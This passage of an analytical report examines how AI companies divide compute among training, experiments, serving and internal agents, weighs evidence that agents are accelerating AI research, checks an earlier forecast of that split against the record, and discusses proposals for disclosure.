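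Their conclusion is more secure than this range suggests, because the 9 per cent is probably much too high. The earlier calculation reduced it to 2.6 per cent, below the lowest of these thresholds, by allowing for experiments that don't run any faster. But METR describes the calibration as "very loose", and it averages over more than a year in which agents improved a great deal, so the gain from the latest models could be well above the average.

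A METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, collected forecasts before most of this happened. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 8 per cent.

### More code, more experiments and faster progress

AI companies have published several signs that agents are speeding up their research. Most of these signs are measures of activities that contribute to progress, such as writing code or running experiments, but these activities can grow much faster than progress does.

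#### Code

By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for what appears to be the same report. Neither figure measures how much more code the company produced, since the total could have stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that the total did grow, with each engineer merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but agents may use more lines than people for the same job.

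According to The Next Web, the extra code made human review the new constraint at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps only as much as that step's share of the time allows. If writing code took a fraction p of the work and now goes eight times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/8)

If writing code used to take 40 per cent of the time, the whole process becomes 1.5 times as fast. The overall pace would double only if writing code used to take 57 per cent of the time and every extra line were as useful as the old ones.

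#### Experiments

OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per experimenter in August 2026, but growth in its compute may explain less of this than it seems to. Its total compute quadrupled in 2025, but R&D's share of spending fell from 74 to about 50 per cent, so R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year. If OpenAI's research staff grew at that rate, the change in R&D compute per person was between a fall of about 10 per cent and a rise of about 35 per cent.

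If compute per person barely grew, the record means OpenAI's average experiment got smaller or its researchers left fewer chips idle. Either would save compute and support the case that researchers can substitute for it. But OpenAI hasn't published the average size of its experiments, and its compute split for 2026 is unknown, so R&D compute per person could have risen sharply just before the record.

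A company may also run more experiments because its researchers choose them less carefully. A researcher who used to think for a week before starting one test may now let an agent start ten and keep the best. If the ten tests use ten times the compute and lead to the same improvement as the one test would have, the company makes a tenth as much progress per unit of compute.

#### Tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, though over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human help. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include many of the most important research tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

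Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D is also a share of tasks. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" means AL4. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, but none had reached AL5.

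Human work can limit research even if agents and chips are unlimited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for a company in which AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest:

maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the capacity of the human staff alone. σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and it has to be below 1. When σ is near zero, the formula becomes L ÷ (1 − α), because everyone moves to the tasks that AI can't do. If those are half of all tasks, each of them gets twice as many people as before, and research can at most double in speed.

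With α at 26 per cent, the limit is 1.35 times the human-only pace for σ near zero and 1.8 times for σ at 0.5. With α at 90 per cent, the limits for the same two values of σ are 10 times and 100 times. Neither of Anthropic's percentages is a measure of α, since people still supervise the 26 per cent and closely direct the rest of the 90 per cent. The limits vary so widely that a count of automated tasks is a poor guide to the possible speed-up unless it also includes what people still have to do.

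#### Progress

Anthropic judges its overall pace more cautiously than one might infer from its activity figures. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe it was moving twice as fast. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its research staff.

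The engineers' claim to be four times as productive could be consistent with research being less than twice as fast overall if experiments are an important limit. In a Cobb–Douglas function, four times as much labour makes research less than twice as fast only when labour's exponent is below 0.5. But if the engineers were really only twice as productive, research would be less than twice as fast with any exponent below 1. The gap between the claimed productivity gain and the overall speedup is therefore evidence for an experiment bottleneck only to the extent that the fourfold figure is accurate.

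There is good reason to doubt the fourfold claim. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to the claim in a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, writing that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true.

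METR's review also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. Even if Claude can't replace a research scientist, it could still greatly accelerate research, provided the scientists can concentrate on the work that Claude can't do.

### An experiment that would separate them

Fortune describes a few OpenAI researchers as comfortable with many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. Comparing the two groups' output would be easy but misleading, because the heavy users may have been more productive already or may work on problems that suit agents.

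Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign labour and experiment compute to research teams, using agents for the extra labour to save money. A company could divide its teams into four groups. One keeps its usual resources, one gets ten times the agent labour, one gets twice the experiment compute, and one gets both increases. The table shows each group's expected research input relative to the first group's. The values come from the CES function with a weight of 0.3 on labour, on the assumption that agents do all the labour.

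| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the agents | Twice the experiment compute | Both | Both ÷ product of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 2.63 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 1.66 | 3.76 | 0.83 |

The last column identifies the elasticity. The group with both gains more than the product of the two separate gains if agents and experiments are complements, and less if they are substitutes. The second column can't identify the elasticity on its own, because a small gain from extra agents could mean either that they substitute poorly for experiments or that labour has a low weight.

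The company would have to record how much code each team merged, how many experiments it ran and how much progress it made. To measure progress, it could add each team's improvements to the same large training run and see how much less compute the run needs to reach a fixed score. If extra agents increased code and experiments but not the compute saved, the company would know that code and experiment counts are poor measures of research. Running the comparison at large scale takes a lot of compute, but a small-scale test would not show whether the improvements carry over to larger runs.

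The number of teams is a harder problem. Suppose a fairly lucky team makes 1.6 times as much progress as a typical one. The company would then need roughly 160 teams in each of the four groups, or more than 600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an elasticity of 0.5 from 1. An organisation with 1,500 researchers in teams of five has 300 teams. It could rotate each team through the four conditions, but discoveries made with extra compute would then carry over into the months without it. Teams also share ideas, which would make the differences between groups look smaller than they are.

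As an easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The managers' answers would be guesses of the kind METR distrusts. A company whose compute grows every month could instead assign some of its new chips to teams by lottery, so that no team loses anything it already has.

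## Checking forecasts of the split and tracking it over time

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how the leading company in that scenario would divide its compute. Dean based this company on OpenAI and called the split a best guess, not an informed forecast. The later figures also depend on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario.

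| Dean's category | Closest category used so far | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Final training runs and some experiments | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | Data generation and perhaps some rollouts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | Internal use | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
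| External deployment | Serving | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | Serving or internal use, depending on what the company monitors | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean's summary puts outside customers' share of compute at about 20 per cent at the end of 2027, but the detailed table puts it at 13 per cent. The lower figure fits the rest of the forecast better, because 13 per cent of the company's 15 million H100-equivalents is about 2 million, the number Dean expected customers to use.

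### The reasoning behind the shares

Training's share stays at 40 per cent until the company has pre-trained a very large model. In 2027 the company starts no other large pre-training run and only gives that model more post-training, so training's share halves. The 40 per cent figure is poorly supported. Dean describes OpenAI using 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training and 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Together these total 650,000 chip-months, or 22 per cent of a year's compute from a fleet averaging 250,000 H100s.

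Data generation starts at 20 per cent because Dean thought OpenAI was using existing models to write training material for its reasoning models. Dean guessed that OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for each one it kept. Data generation grows with post-training.

The share of compute used for experiments rises to 35 per cent because AI researchers become plentiful and the compute to test their ideas becomes scarce. Running those researchers never takes more than 6 per cent, since a larger share would add to a surplus of labour and leave fewer chips for experiments. Someone who thinks extra AI researchers can easily make up for scarce experiments should expect the researchers' share to be higher.

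By Dean's figures, six per cent of such a large fleet would run 300,000 copies of a model at once in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents in August 2026, though many of them were probably waiting rather than working.

Serving's share of compute falls because the company delays releasing its best models while it uses them for research. Dean still expected revenue to triple, from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027. Serving compute grows only about 1.6-fold, so revenue per serving chip would have to nearly double. That is plausible because Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving grew sixfold in a year.

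Dean assumed that a monitoring model using a tenth as much compute per token would check half of all tokens, adding 5 per cent to the compute for the monitored work. On that assumption, monitoring would take only 1 per cent of compute in late 2027. The table's figure of 4 per cent is closer to the share implied by OpenAI's later estimate of a 20 per cent overhead.

### How the forecast compares with the record

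Dean was nearly right about the size of the company but much less accurate about how it would split its compute. The forecast for 2025 was an average of 1 million H100-equivalents and revenue of $14 billion. OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million, based on Epoch AI's year-end estimates, and had revenue of $13.1 billion.

| Use and year | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, 2024 | 33% | 26% (OpenAI) |
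| Serving, 2025 | 30% | About 50% (OpenAI) |
| Serving, 2026 | 28% | Up to 34% (Anthropic, first half); OpenAI unknown |
| Final training runs, 2024 | 40% | 7% (OpenAI, released models) |
| Final training runs, 2026 | 40% | 2–4% (OpenAI, Astra only) |
| Experiments, data generation and internal use, 2024 | 25% | 66% (OpenAI) |
| Data generation alone, any year | 20–27% | No comparison possible |
| Internal use, 2025 | 3% | No comparison possible |
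| Internal use, 2026 | 4% | About 1% (OpenAI, August); 1–4% (Anthropic, August) |
| Any use, 2027 | See the forecast above | Too early to compare |

Serving grew faster than Dean expected. The forecast is in H100-equivalents and the record is in dollars, but this difference can't explain the error for serving in 2025. For 30 per cent of OpenAI's chips to have cost half of its compute budget, a chip-hour for customers would have had to cost 2.3 times as much as one for research.

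The large gap for training comes partly from different definitions. Dean seems to count most large runs as training, whereas Epoch AI's estimate includes only the runs that produced released models. Under the narrower definition, experiments already used a large share of compute in 2024. If data generation took 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute that year and internal use 1 per cent, about 45 per cent went to experiments and idle time. A company that reports 35 per cent for experiments in 2027 may therefore not have changed how it divides its compute.

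The 2026 forecast for internal use is towards the top of the range of estimates. The 3 per cent figure for 2025 was probably too high, because OpenAI's median researcher made little use of agents until early 2026.

Progress may have been faster than in the scenario. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the recent acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A faster pace neither confirms the forecast's split nor conflicts with the low estimates for internal use, since agents in the forecast take only 6 per cent of compute even when they have sped up research many times over.

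The forecast's main claim is still untested, because it predicts that no share will change by more than five percentage points before 2027. Anthropic's accounts could be used to test it. Serving accounted for at most 34 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share falls in proportion to Dean's figures, it will be about 24 per cent in early 2027 and 16 per cent by the end of that year. If it stays near 34 per cent, Anthropic isn't shifting compute away from customers as predicted.

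Chan and colleagues cite an article by Erdil and Barnett with the opposite emphasis, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). If its title is right, customers should be able to outbid researchers for chips, and serving would take a growing share, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, though the article isn't itself a forecast of the split. Epoch AI's argument for using comparable amounts of compute for training and inference also points to a larger share for customers than Dean's 13 per cent.

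### Signs of a shift towards internal use

Outsiders can look for a shift before any company reports one. The easiest sign to check is R&D compute growing faster than serving, as Anthropic's accounts already show. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its R&D compute grew about fivefold and its serving compute about 2.6-fold. Internal agents can account for little of the R&D growth. Even if they used 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute, the top of the likely range, they would account for less than $0.4 billion of the $4.7 billion increase.

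Two innocent explanations are that the company was training an unusually large model or that it had learned to serve customers with less compute. Several quarters of data on R&D compute, broken down by use, could rule out the first, because a training run ends while agents keep working. The number of tokens served would test the second. If it kept pace with demand, the company was still meeting customers' needs with a smaller share of its chips.

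Another sign is tighter limits on customers while the company's capacity grows, though demand may simply be growing faster than capacity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months in early 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there wasn't enough compute.

Anthropic's accounts show how severe such a shortage can be even when the split doesn't change. Quarterly revenue rose 2.35-fold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, while the compute bill rose 1.17-fold. With the same split, prices and efficiency, the company would have had half as much compute for each dollar of demand. To rule out such a shortage, an outsider would need to know how much compute was assigned to customers. If that amount stayed flat while total capacity grew and customers were still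 waiting, the company was keeping the new chips for itself. A good time to check whether limits loosen is when a large block of capacity arrives, such as the Colossus 1 data centre that Anthropic began renting in May 2026.

A company may also use its best models internally for longer before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about during an 11-week investigation. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, so it had held that model back from release for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November.

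METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so keeping a model back isn't new. A longer gap between training and release could be due to safety testing, or to a plan to release a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. Four dates would help distinguish these explanations: when training ended, when staff began using the model, when it passed its safety tests and when customers got it. Heavy internal use long after a model has passed its tests would suggest a shift toward internal use. A shortage of chips to serve the model is harder to rule out, because a company can cause that shortage by keeping chips for research.

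A longer gap also hides progress from anyone who tracks only released models. METR found that, with unreleased models included, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos.

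The remaining sign is a rise in agent spending per researcher. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent spending grew about fourfold between June and late August 2026. If the company's compute was still quadrupling each year, it grew about 1.4-fold over the same three months. Agents' share of compute would then have risen about 2.8-fold, assuming that the number of researchers stayed the same and that heavier users' spending grew at the same rate as the median researcher's.

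A higher price per token could explain part of the apparent increase. If a new model doubled the price but used no more compute per token, the share rose only 1.4-fold. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many chip-hours agents use instead of their cost at API prices. It would also need to publish the mean or total, not just the median.

The four signs aren't independent, because a single much better model may need a large training run, attract more customers than the company can serve, take longer to test and cost more per token when staff use it. If the signs fade within a few months of the model's release, the model is the more likely cause. A lasting shift in the split becomes more likely if they persist after the company has added capacity and finished testing.

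### Proposals for regular disclosure

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the length of training for several of their largest models. Without these details, estimates of the compute used in final training runs will become less accurate.

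In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and its effects. One is how companies divide their compute among pre-training, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers. They consider this fairly easy to collect, because companies already track compute to control costs and plan capacity. The main work would be sorting computing jobs into categories, which an automatic classifier could do.

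This proposal would give forecasters most of the information they lack and let them see whether internal inference is growing faster than inference for customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. However, a more efficient model could reduce internal inference even as agents do more of the research.

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. But a government would need each company's figures to notice that one was using a much larger share of its compute for internal agents than the others. For example, if four of five equally large companies use 2 per cent of their compute for internal agents and the fifth uses 20 per cent, the industry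 average is 5.6 per cent.

Another measure, the number of researchers, is less sensitive but harder to interpret. A falling headcount could mean AI is replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring until then.

Surveys of staff can't replace data on compute, although they are easy to run. METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic had used in a February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Todd described another survey, in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share of researchers with that view could be from almost none to 27 per cent.

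Measuring how much code researchers write has a similar problem. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code, they would be 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive. But without Anthropic's internal data, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from wordier code.

#### What companies offer to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both support more disclosure. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until then, OpenAI says it will keep reporting its own progress while protecting proprietary information. Its September figures cover agent use in detail but omit the share of compute that agents use.

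Anthropic plans to repeat its September measurements and wants other companies to publish similar ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry lacks standard methods and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that Anthropic examined how it used all of its compute during one week in July but published only the shares for safety. It may therefore already have the full split for that week.

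Outside reviewers could check such figures without companies having to publish all the underlying records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. Outside review would address a weakness that Chan and colleagues see in their own proposal, that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

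The METR investigation tested how much the public learns from such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

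Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

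That is a strong objection to publishing research methods but a weaker one to publishing a few percentages. Percentages can still reveal something. If the share of compute a company uses for data generation suddenly doubled, rivals would guess that it had found a better way to use generated data.

#### The most useful figures

Forecasters would benefit most from knowing the share of chip-hours that a company's own agents use each quarter, excluding rollouts, evaluations and the jobs agents launch. Estimates of this share for OpenAI's research organisation in August 2026 run from 0.1 to 4 per cent, a 40-fold range. The suggested range for final training runs' share of R&D spending is 5 to 25 per cent, which is only fivefold.

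The next most useful figure would be OpenAI's split of compute between R&D and serving customers, which has no public estimate after 2025. With it, forecasters could check whether the company kept shifting compute towards customers in 2026. It would also help to know when staff first used each new model, because forecasters could then measure how far public models lag behind the ones doing research.

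A company could meet most of these needs by publishing the percentages of its compute that go to three uses each quarter: serving customers, internal agents and all other R&D. Combining experiments, training and data generation into one figure would hide which research methods it favoured, and publishing six months late would make the figures less useful to rivals. The company shouldn't round to the nearest five percentage points, because internal agents would appear as zero until their share reached 2.5 per cent.
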